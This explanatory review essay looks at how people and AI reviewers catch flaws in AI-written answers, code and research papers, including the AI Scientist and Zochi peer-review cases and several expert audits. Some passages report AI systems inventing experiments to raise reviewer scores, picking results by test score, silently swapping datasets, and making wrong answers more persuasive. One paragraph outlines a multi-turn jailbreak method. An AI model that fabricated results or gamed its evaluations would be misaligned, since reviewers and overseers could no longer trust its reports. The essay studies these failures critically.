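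If this explanation is right, people should find only the errors that leave visible traces. The results from Gu and colleagues fit this, since analysts noticed misread data more often than misread questions. In the reading experiment, the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and in one the model began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, and people accepted more wrong answers.

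More of the same checking also shouldn't help much, because a test is only useful if it covers a case that the program gets wrong. Wen's programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, but they made more mistakes.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a more direct test by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, who showed people the same kind of answer with and without an explanation. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or the explanations contained inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping people check it.

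Fluency can't be the whole explanation. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read than the untrained model's, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. This obscurity misled evaluators because those who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs passed.

Saunders's labelers also missed most of the flaws that people had deliberately hidden in summaries, so the problem isn't limited to mistakes made by AI. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether analysts caught the same errors without an explanation. Some of their analysts may have missed the error in the November task because "how many items" is ambiguous, and they might have missed it in a colleague's spreadsheet too.

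### Whether doubt leads to checking

There is little evidence on whether people who doubt an AI's answer go on to check it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as product searches, medical decisions and quizzes. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and also between trying to check an answer and finding the error.

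All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six examine checking and two examine doubt, but none examines both doubt and checking. So when a warning makes people rely less on an AI, we usually can't tell whether they checked its answers more carefully or just became less willing to accept them.

General warnings about AI seem to have little effect on how people use its output. In one randomized trial from the review, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Similarly, people who said they distrusted AI code suggestions still used them without checking.

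Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers and recorded how 77 participants used the model to solve a quiz, summarise articles and plan a trip. Those who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip reading the material first. They also sometimes hesitated over false information and then accepted it anyway, so they may have had doubts they didn't resolve. Participants who relied on the model less read the task carefully and looked up specific details.

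The review also describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 participants answered reasoning and estimation questions with a model's advice. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer all reduced overreliance in at least some settings. But they generally didn't make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in people's threshold for accepting advice than a higher d', the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

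Specific information about a model's weaknesses looks more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors and rely on the system appropriately across three kinds of task. Code reviewers also did much better when researchers told them to look for security problems. But it is hard to know what to tell people. Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment with management consultants as evidence that even experts in a subject can struggle to recognise where AI is likely to perform poorly.

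## AI-written papers that passed blind peer review

Since early 2025, several companies have announced that papers written by their AI systems passed peer review. The reviewers were researchers judging a whole paper, and any flaws were real mistakes rather than planted ones. In the best-documented case, the paper had serious flaws that don't appear in its published reviews.

### The AI Scientist at a machine-learning workshop

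The AI Scientist is a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It comes up with a research idea, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes a paper about the results. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focused on negative results and accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

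The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. One of the three got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

Nobody edited the text, code or results, but people chose what to submit. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and more detailed report on the same experiment, the system produced about 40 ideas and the team picked three. The system then ran the whole process several times for each idea, and the team submitted the best paper for each. Lu and colleagues say they considered whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right.

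The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed review, so the workshop never formally accepted this one. The organisers skipped the meta-review, in which they normally make the final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, but they told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

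### Flaws in the paper that passed

The paper is about teaching a small neural network to do arithmetic. The network, an LSTM, reads an expression such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory called its hidden state. The paper proposes a penalty for large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next, to help the network with combinations of numbers it hadn't seen in training. The paper reports that the penalty didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

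When the team reviewed the code, they found that it doesn't apply the penalty to the hidden state, so the experiments didn't test the method that the paper describes. The code instead penalises differences between the embeddings of neighbouring symbols. An embedding is the list of numbers that an LSTM first converts a symbol into, and it is the same wherever the symbol appears. The network can reduce this penalty by making the embeddings more alike, but that would make it harder to tell a 3 from a 7, which may be why the penalty sometimes hurt performance.

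The test data was also flawed. The paper says that none of its 200 test expressions appeared in training, which is essential for testing whether the network can handle new combinations. But the code drew both sets at random from the same small pool of single-digit expressions. When Yamada and colleagues generated the data again ten times, using addition and multiplication, about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

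The real overlap was probably almost complete. With the digits 1 to 9 and two operators, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that a given expression is missing from 1,000 random training examples is

(161/162)^1000 ≈ 0.002

so about 99.8% of the test expressions would also have been in the training set. The 57% may come from counting repeated test expressions only once, since 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is about 57% of 200. If that is what happened, the team understated the flaw even with the code in front of them. They judged the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop.

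The table compares some of the flaws that the team found with what reviewers could have seen and what they raised.

| Flaw | Visible in the PDF? | Raised in the published reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty applies to embeddings, not hidden states | No, only in the code | No; one reviewer repeated the wrong description |
| Test expressions also appear in the training set | Readers could only suspect it | No |
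| Some of the listed settings, such as a dropout rate, are wrong | No, only in the code | No |
| The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the original 1997 paper | Yes, to someone who knows the field | No |
| The text says an added "attention" component made little difference, but the graph shows it reaching 100% accuracy, well above the basic network | Yes | No |
| A caption reports falling accuracy, but the graph shows rising loss (a measure of error) | Yes | No |
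| The text says larger embeddings didn't consistently help, but the graph shows accuracy rising and then levelling off | Yes | No |
| The paper assumes that a lower penalty means the network has learned to combine known parts | Yes | Partly; reviewers asked why the penalty should help |

Readers could have suspected the overlap because the paper gives "3+4" and "7*2" as examples and says it used 1,000 training expressions. Someone who counted the possible expressions of this kind might have doubted that the test set was new. But the paper doesn't say that all the numbers had one digit.

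Five of the eight flaws were visible in the PDF, and the published reviews touched on only one of them. This isn't a detection rate, since the team's list may be incomplete and the reviewers may have noticed errors they thought too minor to mention. The result still resembles the medical journal experiment, in which the median reviewer reported two of eight planted errors. Reviewers seem to overlook citations in particular. ACL (2026), a language-processing conference, found references to works that don't exist in more than 100 papers it had accepted.

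The reviewers mainly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should work, tests on other kinds of network, and tasks beyond simple arithmetic. These are sensible requests for more work, but not challenges to the reported results.

The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 was fairly confident (4 out of 5). They described the penalty as applying to the hidden state and praised the experiments for revealing why it didn't work. They also wrote that the paper tested only one architecture, although the appendix compares the LSTM with a simpler network and with a version with attention. The reviewer may not have read the appendix, which contains the clearest contradiction between text and graph.

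In the second published review, which is short, the reviewer gave the paper a 6 and reported a confidence of 2. On the workshop's scale, that confidence rating means the reviewer quite likely didn't understand central parts of the paper. The third reviewer didn't respond when the team asked for permission to publish their review.

This kind of bug is also more likely to pass review at a workshop on negative results than at most venues. If a coding mistake stops a method from working, there is no improvement to report, so most venues would never be sent a paper about it. At this workshop, a method that failed because of a bug could look like the kind of result the organisers wanted.

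The workshop rejected the system's other two papers. One, on the effects of mislabelled training data, had errors that were easier to see. Numbers in the text didn't match the graphs, some citations appeared as question marks, and a figure that should have shown the effect of a remedy showed something else. These errors may have contributed to the low scores. If so, the reviewers were better at catching careless presentation than a mismatch between a paper and its code.

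### Zochi at a main conference

Another company, Intology, got a paper by its system Zochi into a much more selective venue, the main conference of ACL (2025), which accepted about 20% of submissions (1,700 of more than 8,300). According to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*, the paper received a meta-review score of 4, placing it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

The paper, *Tempest*, is about jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce content it should refuse to produce. Its method works over several turns of conversation, trying many versions in parallel and building on the ones in which the chatbot has partly complied. Intology reports that the method succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 and every time against the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

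People took part in Zochi's work at several points, although Intology announced that it had passed peer review "independently". They chose the general topic, made the figures and corrected formatting and minor writing errors. Before submitting, they went through several rounds of internal review and checked all the results and code. They also wrote the reply to the reviewers.

The internal review matters most. If Zochi had applied a method to the wrong part of a network, Intology's staff could have found and fixed the mistake before any reviewer saw the paper. The reply to reviewers also matters because it can persuade them to raise their scores. ACL's decision is therefore evidence about what Zochi and its developers can do together.

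It is also weak evidence about whether reviewers catch AI mistakes. Intology's announcement doesn't list any flaws that remained in the paper, so there is nothing to compare the reviews with. The company has released a technical report, but it covers an earlier version of the system, according to *Zochi (Intology)*.

Intology had already drawn criticism for submitting AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops, including an earlier version of Tempest. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that Sakana AI told ICLR's leaders about its experiment and got the reviewers' consent. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Intology and another company, Autoscience, had done neither. Several academics accused the two companies of using reviewers for publicity.

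According to a forum post titled *AI-authored papers*, Intology replied that AI should not be credited as an author and that the company was discussing with the workshop organisers whether and how to present the results. In its later ACL announcement, Intology said that it had submitted only one paper to avoid overwhelming the review process, and argued that people should judge a contribution by its substance rather than its source. Submitting one paper limits the reviewers' workload, but neither point explains why the company didn't ask the ICLR reviewers for their consent.

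### Other AI-written papers

Autoscience announced in March 2025, before Sakana AI made its own announcement, that its system Carl had several papers accepted at ICLR. R&D World (2025) noted this in a correction to its coverage of The AI Scientist. Sakana AI describes what appears to be the same work without naming the company. It says people wrote the section on related research, polished the language and edited the citations. The papers went to a track for very short papers that aims to be inclusive. The organisers accepted them even though their public reviews recommended rejection on average.

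Sakana AI has an interest in downplaying a competitor's achievement. But if its account is right, a paper can be said to have "passed peer review" even when most of its reviewers wanted to reject it.

Acceptances at Agents4Science, a conference organised by researchers at Stanford in October 2025, shouldn't be counted together with the ICLR and ACL results, because they don't show how people would have judged the papers without knowing who wrote them. Each paper openly had an AI system as its main author, and AI systems also did most of the reviewing. The organisers made the submissions and reviews public, and the reviews are useful for studying what AI reviewers detect in AI-written papers.

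### How much one acceptance shows

A paper can get into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions without being especially good. The AI Scientist's paper scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers, according to Sakana AI, but it only had to beat about 30% of submissions to get in. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could get one of three papers into such a workshop.

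One acceptance among three papers is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 6% to 79% (95% Wilson interval). If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Even if each had only a 30% chance, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time. The acceptance rate would also apply only to papers that people had picked from a larger pool.

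Yamada and colleagues write that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes peer review, and left the question of how often it could do so for later. They also reported the two failures and published all three papers, which makes their result much easier to interpret than if they had announced only the success.

Other developers could submit many papers and report only the successes. With *n* papers that each have a chance *p* of acceptance, the chance of at least one success is

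1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten papers each had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted about 65% of the time. Jeff Clune, who helped lead the AI Scientist project, told Scientific American that one of its papers costs around $140 to produce, so ten would cost about $1,400. The same problem arises across companies, since a company whose papers are all rejected is unlikely to announce it.

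Acceptance also depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

These two figures are consistent because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. Suppose each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers and they disagree on 25 of them. Then the first committee accepted about 12 or 13 papers that the second rejected, which is half of its 25 acceptances. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37 or 38, so the real committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a huge amount.

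At a workshop that accepts 70% of papers, a second committee would probably agree with most of the acceptances. If the two committees also disagreed about a quarter of the papers, the second would reject only around 18% of those the first accepted. This greater consistency doesn't make an acceptance more meaningful, because the second committee would accept most papers too.

These experiments measure whether committees agree, but two committees can agree and both be wrong. Reviewers usually judge a paper from its PDF and don't have to check the code, so several committees could all have read The AI Scientist's paper without learning that it had tested the wrong penalty. The independent test of an earlier AI Scientist and the shadow evaluations in the next section involved a closer look at the work itself.

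### Whether blind review is a fair test

Lu and colleagues call blind review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system. Human scientists have to pass the same test, and reviewers who don't know that an AI wrote a paper can't mark it down for that reason. Sakana AI makes a similar argument when it asks whether authors should disclose the use of AI only after reviewers have judged the science.

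The experiment can't show that AI-written papers have more hidden flaws than human ones, because nobody examined the human papers in the same way. The code review that exposed the worst flaws in The AI Scientist's paper was much stricter than anything the other 40 submissions had to pass. Some of those submissions may also have had test data that overlapped with their training data. This is a good argument for comparing how reviewers respond to human and AI work.

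Passing blind peer review doesn't prove that a paper is right. Lu and colleagues themselves compare their experiment to a Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. A paper can look like competent human work and still report an experiment that didn't happen as described.

Schneider objected that the workshop where the developers ran the test set a low bar, and Clune called the papers "okay but not great". Yanan Sui, who oversees workshops for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to greatly worsen the strain on the review system. He says the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written submissions, but that journals and conferences usually can't detect them reliably.

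Acceptance could also become a worse measure if developers start to optimise for it. In the experiment on training models for human approval, the model's answers became more convincing without becoming much more accurate, and the same could happen with papers. Sakana AI warns against AI research that exists only to pass peer review.

Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that reads a PDF and predicts whether a conference would accept the paper. They use its scores to argue that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models. They report that it matches conference decisions about as well as one human committee matches another. On papers from 2025, it predicted acceptance for 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. At NeurIPS, the second human committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted and 17% of those the first had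 rejected.

If accepting an accepted paper counts as a hit and accepting a rejected one counts as a false alarm, d' is about 0.9 for both the Automated Reviewer and the human committee. The Automated Reviewer was about as good as the committee at telling accepted papers from rejected ones, but much more willing to accept. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different conferences. Both were compared with another committee's decisions, and neither result measures how often the papers were correct. Like most human reviewers, the Automated Reviewer is given only the PDF, so a higher score from it wouldn't rule out a mismatch between text and code like the one in The AI Scientist's own workshop paper.

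## Expert audits of AI-written research

Specialists auditing AI-written papers have variously had the paper's code, a log of every experiment, several days to read them, or long experience with the research question.

### An independent test of the first AI Scientist

Sakana AI released an earlier version of its AI Scientist in 2024, before the one whose paper passed peer review at a workshop. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the earlier version themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They gave it a topic (reducing the energy that recommendation algorithms use), a small working program, one dataset of film ratings and two starting ideas. The system added ten ideas. It couldn't get the code to run for five of the 12, and wrote manuscripts about the other seven.

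Four of the seven manuscripts had wrong or invented numbers (57%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 84%). Four had structural faults, such as missing figures or a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here". The median manuscript cited five works, and only 5 of the 34 total citations were from 2020 or later.

Reviewers could have spotted many of these problems from the text. One manuscript claimed that its algorithm was more energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116. Memory use had gone up, and the manuscript didn't discuss whether the one-second difference was more than noise.

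Other faults were in the code. One experiment was about cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by splitting the data into several parts and testing on each. A recent variant called e-fold adjusts the number of parts to save energy. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two every time. It also never reran the standard method, and the results made e-fold look better than that method. Beel and colleagues point out that e-fold can save energy but can't outperform the standard method, so someone who knew the technique would have been suspicious even without seeing the code.

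The system judged novelty by searching an academic database for keywords. It labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including e-fold, which Beel and colleagues had supplied and which was already in the same database under that name.

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, but it missed all the most serious flaws that Beel and colleagues had found. When they gave it ten human-written papers, it recommended rejecting all five that human reviewers had accepted and four of the five they had rejected. Since it rejected nearly everything, its rejection of the seven manuscripts is weak evidence that it can tell good papers from bad.

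Beel and colleagues tested only one topic and one dataset, with a language model from 2024. They think an instructor who didn't check the code might pass such a manuscript as coursework, but they didn't test this.

### Checking manuscripts against code and results

A team at the University of Tokyo built a more capable system that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers checked the system's manuscripts against the actual code and results.

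They used three published papers as starting points, two of which they had written themselves. For each one, they generated six manuscripts and chose the best for the audit. None of these three manuscripts cited works that don't exist or used a method that leaked test data. The developers did find four kinds of misstatement:

| Misstatement | What the developers found | What a reviewer would need to notice it |
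|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant citations | Real papers cited in places where they didn't fit | Knowledge of the cited papers |
| Unclear descriptions of the method | One manuscript described a step that was optional in the code and never used | The code |
| Overread figures | Claims about findings that the figures didn't show | The figures in the manuscript |
| Experiments that never took place | Two manuscripts described extra analyses that nobody had run | The result files |

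The invented experiments are the most serious of these. They were in the supplementary analyses, which readers check less closely than the main results. The system had explicit instructions not to include experiments that didn't exist.

Miyai and colleagues saw how this could happen while developing the system, which revised its drafts in response to comments from an AI reviewer. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the system often made them up, and its review score rose. Telling it not to invent data wasn't enough. It also needed a clear, detailed summary of the real results, and even then it still invented some.

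An AI reviewer's scores were a poor guide to whether a manuscript contained invented numbers or claims. For one starting paper, the reviewer scored two manuscripts higher (6.25 and 6.50) than the one the developers had picked (6). When the developers read these two, they found more invented numbers and claims.

Recognising some errors requires knowledge of the field, even when the code is available. One of the starting papers was about distinguishing images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. By convention, test programs in this field process images in batches that each contain only one of the two kinds. The system improved its results by adjusting each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. But these statistics depend on which kind of image the batch contains, so the method benefited from the way the test was organised. The code ran without errors and the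 accuracy did go up, but Miyai and colleagues say an expert would immediately see that the improvement was invalid.

The team also submitted earlier versions of the manuscripts to Agents4Science, the conference with AI reviewers. The reviews generally called the work technically sound and praised its comprehensive ablation studies. Their main criticisms were that the improvements were small, the ideas were only moderately new, there were too few comparisons, and the theory was thin. The conference rejected the papers. These criticisms were reasonable, but none addressed whether the text matched the results.

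The developers audited their own system, so they had an interest in making it look good, although they were unusually open about its failures. They didn't give a total number of misstatements or check human-written papers in the same way.

### Four faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much easier it is to find faults with the code and logs. They studied four faults that can make a machine-learning result look better than it is:

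- **Unsuitable benchmark choice.** A benchmark is a standard test. Researchers with 20 benchmarks to choose from might report results on only the four easiest.
- **Data leakage.** Information from the test data gets into the training. If 300 of 1,000 test questions were also in the training set, a model could answer those from memory.
- **Metric misuse.** Researchers choose a measure that hides a failure. If 5% of emails are spam, a filter that catches no spam at all is still 95% accurate.
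- **Reporting only the best of many runs.** Suppose 20 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best of them will typically get about 59 right, and a paper that reports only that model will seem to show some skill.

Luo and colleagues first checked whether two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, commit these faults. They invented a puzzle with sequences of coloured shapes, so that the underlying language models couldn't have seen it before.

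To test for leakage, the auditors randomly changed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. With 20% of the answers wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 80%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another, but not because it had looked at the test answers. The code showed that it had often replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or made-up data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

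The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which result to report. Researchers normally pick a model using separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave the systems five candidate experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the worst validation result had the best test result. The AI Scientist picked this candidate 49% of the time, but never picked it before the reversal, when its test score was also the worst.

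The AI Scientist also preferred easy benchmarks when it had the best previous score on each. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list. Neither system seemed to choose metrics to make its results look better, but the order of the metrics in the instructions partly affected their choices.

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 research projects, half of which had it. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the paper alone, and d' is calculated from the two rates.

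| Fault | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark choice | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% | 0.4 → 1.3 |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% | −0.2 → 1.7 |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% | −0.1 → 1.3 |
| Reporting only the best run | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% | 0.2 → 1.1 |

Accuracy here is the share of all 200 projects that the model classified correctly, so tossing a coin would give 50%. The rise from 45.5% to 80.0% for data leakage is easy to misread as the share of leaks that the model found. That share rose from 47% to 83%, while the false alarm rate fell from 56% to 22%. (These two rates imply an accuracy of 80.5%, half a point more than the paper reports.)

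With the paper alone, the model performed close to chance on all four faults. With the logs and code, it detected each fault more often, and its false alarm rate fell or hardly changed, so it was recognising faults better rather than just flagging them more readily.

However, the experiment may exaggerate the difference for data leakage. There were too few natural examples, so Luo and colleagues planted leaks by editing the code and changing the logs to match. They don't describe changing the paper. If it stayed the same, it contained no trace of the leak, and no reviewer could have done better than chance from the paper alone. A natural leak might leave clues in the paper, such as a suspiciously high score.

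These rates show where the evidence is, but they don't measure people's skill, because the detector was a language model. A person who reads only the PDF lacks the same information the model lacked. For the same reason, reviewers couldn't have known that The AI Scientist's workshop paper had tested the wrong penalty. A person with the full record still has to find the relevant lines in it, and Luo and colleagues didn't test how well people do that.

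The model also had an easier task than an ordinary reviewer, because its instructions described the fault to look for. It still raised many false alarms. At the rates in the table, if 10% of papers had data leakage, only about 30% of its leakage flags would be correct.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of AI-generated research. This seems sensible, especially since an AI system can easily record everything it does.

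### Looking for copied ideas

Logs and code are much less useful for finding copied ideas, because the evidence is in someone else's paper. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 researchers in language processing to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources.

The researchers examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals on topics they knew well, four examples from Si and colleagues' earlier study of AI-generated ideas, and ten papers by the first AI Scientist. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

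Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to confirm it. Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%). Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors in another six cases, and including those brings the share to 36%.

The published results also give some idea of how often the experts were wrong. Only documents with an initial score of 4 or 5 went to the original authors, who confirmed a score for 18 of them. Six of those 18 ended up with a 2 or 3. The experts therefore seem to have made 24 accusations at first. The original authors upheld 12 and rejected 6, and the other 6 went unanswered. If the authors had also upheld two thirds of the unanswered accusations, the total upheld would be 16 of 50, or 32%.

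A third of the answered accusations failed, which is quite a lot, and Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling the experts to presume plagiarism may have biased them. The original authors aren't neutral judges either, since they may be quick to recognise their own ideas in other people's work. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

The instruction to look for copying seems to have made a difference. One of the published examples proposed a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. Every step matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, but with new names, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in Si's study, whose task was to judge qualities such as novelty and feasibility, had not noticed it. That study found that experts rated AI-generated ideas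 as more novel than human ones.

This fits the code review experiment in which people found far more vulnerabilities when asked to focus on security. But Gupta and Pruthi didn't give the same documents to a second group without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown. The two groups of experts were different people, and may have differed in how well they knew Lin's paper. The study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, and some of those would surely have overlapped with earlier work too.

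Gupta and Pruthi's tests of automated tools suggest why specialists are useful here. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when it had the original next to them, but only 51% when it had to search for the original. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the 36 copies they tried. The hard part is evidently finding the source, and a specialist may have already read it. (All the test documents were copies, so the results don't show how often the tools would accuse an original proposal.)

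### Authors grading an AI's work on their own question

For the shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers who had just spent months on a question to grade an AI agent's work on it as they would a conference submission. Such researchers are often the people who know the question best. Their original papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't find the answers online.

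The study used two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors clearly rejected both of its papers:

| | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
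| Question | Can researchers break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights? | Can a detector warn that a model for tables of data has become less accurate, without knowing the right answers? |
| Overall score (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
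| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the Personas paper, the agent picked the five main traits by hand, and its results didn't hold up when it added more. It trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so the measure could rise even if the model had learned little more than vocabulary. The reviewer, David Africa, also saw little practical use for the method because, by the paper's own account, it worked no better than an existing one.

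In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, accepted the results because he knew from his own work that these particular signals don't help, but he rejected the conclusion as a "proof by example" fallacy.

The TabPFN paper recommended another detector instead. Nguyen recognised it as one of two published methods but couldn't tell which, because the main text and the appendix described it differently. The detector also did much worse on real changes in the data than on artificial ones.

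A careful reader from another field could have noticed the leap in logic, the circular measure and the conflicting descriptions, but recognising the published methods took specialist knowledge. None of these objections required the code or logs, although the experts knew much better than most reviewers what a good answer would look like.

Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. The main agent caught all five cases in which a subagent (a helper it had given part of the work) invented or misreported a result. This agent was newer than the Jr. AI Scientist and had instructions to double-check its subagents' work. Its record was better, but two papers are too few to show that invented results have become rare.

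### Objections the AI reviewers had already raised

The agents received AI reviews of their drafts throughout the project, some from outside tools and some from a subagent that saw only the PDF and a review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For instance, it called the Personas traits "hand-picked" and pointed out that the failure of six statistics in the TabPFN paper didn't prove that nothing else would work.

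But these objections appeared among many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed better data or a new approach. The verdicts were also too mild. The subagent mostly recommended a "Weak Reject", and one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts.

The experts were better than the AI reviewer at recognizing which problems were fatal, but only slightly better at raising the objections in the first place. This difference matters to people who use AI reviews, because an author who receives 50 comments can fix 45 of them and still have a worthless paper if a fatal problem is among the other five.

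The agreement between the human and AI reviews may be less impressive than it looks, because Kirgis and colleagues compared them afterwards, and it's fairly easy to find a criticism in a long list that resembles an expert's main point. Both papers were also bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything, as the first AI Scientist's reviewer nearly did, would have got both verdicts right. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviews reflected the papers' poor quality or would have rejected any paper.

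### How much the experts' verdicts show

The same problem applies to the human reviewers, who wrote the study. They had no sound papers to grade, so their false alarm rate can't be measured. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have judged them more harshly for it.

The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he wouldn't include in a real review. An agent that answered the question well in a different way could have got the same reaction. Both reviewers were co-authors of the study, and some of its lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers disclose this and have published the reviews, so other specialists can check the objections.

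Bias is an unlikely explanation for the rejections because the specific faults, such as a circular measure, would be faults in anyone's paper. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw many of the same failures, including experiments that were too small and a lack of new contributions.

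Two papers are weak evidence of how often such agents fail. Even if 66% of an agent's papers were good enough to accept, the chance of two rejections in a row would be about 12%. Kirgis and colleagues also chose questions that require creativity, and agents may do better on more routine research.

None of these audits can show how many flaws the experts missed. The two-reviewer estimate requires two independent lists of flaws for the same paper, and most of the papers had only one audit.

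In a better shadow evaluation, the authors would also grade a paper on their question by other human researchers, without knowing which paper came from an AI. That would show whether they reject good work too. It would take a lot of work, because each question needs a second research team and experts already spend days grading a single paper in this depth.

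## Review volume and missed flaws in everyday work

Records from companies, open-source projects and conferences show how much people review at work and some of the flaws they miss. They can't give a detection rate, because nobody has counted the flaws in the code changes or papers being reviewed.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label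 for AI-written changes.

The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The average change also grew from about 247 lines to 288, so each reviewer had roughly 2.4 times as many lines to review.

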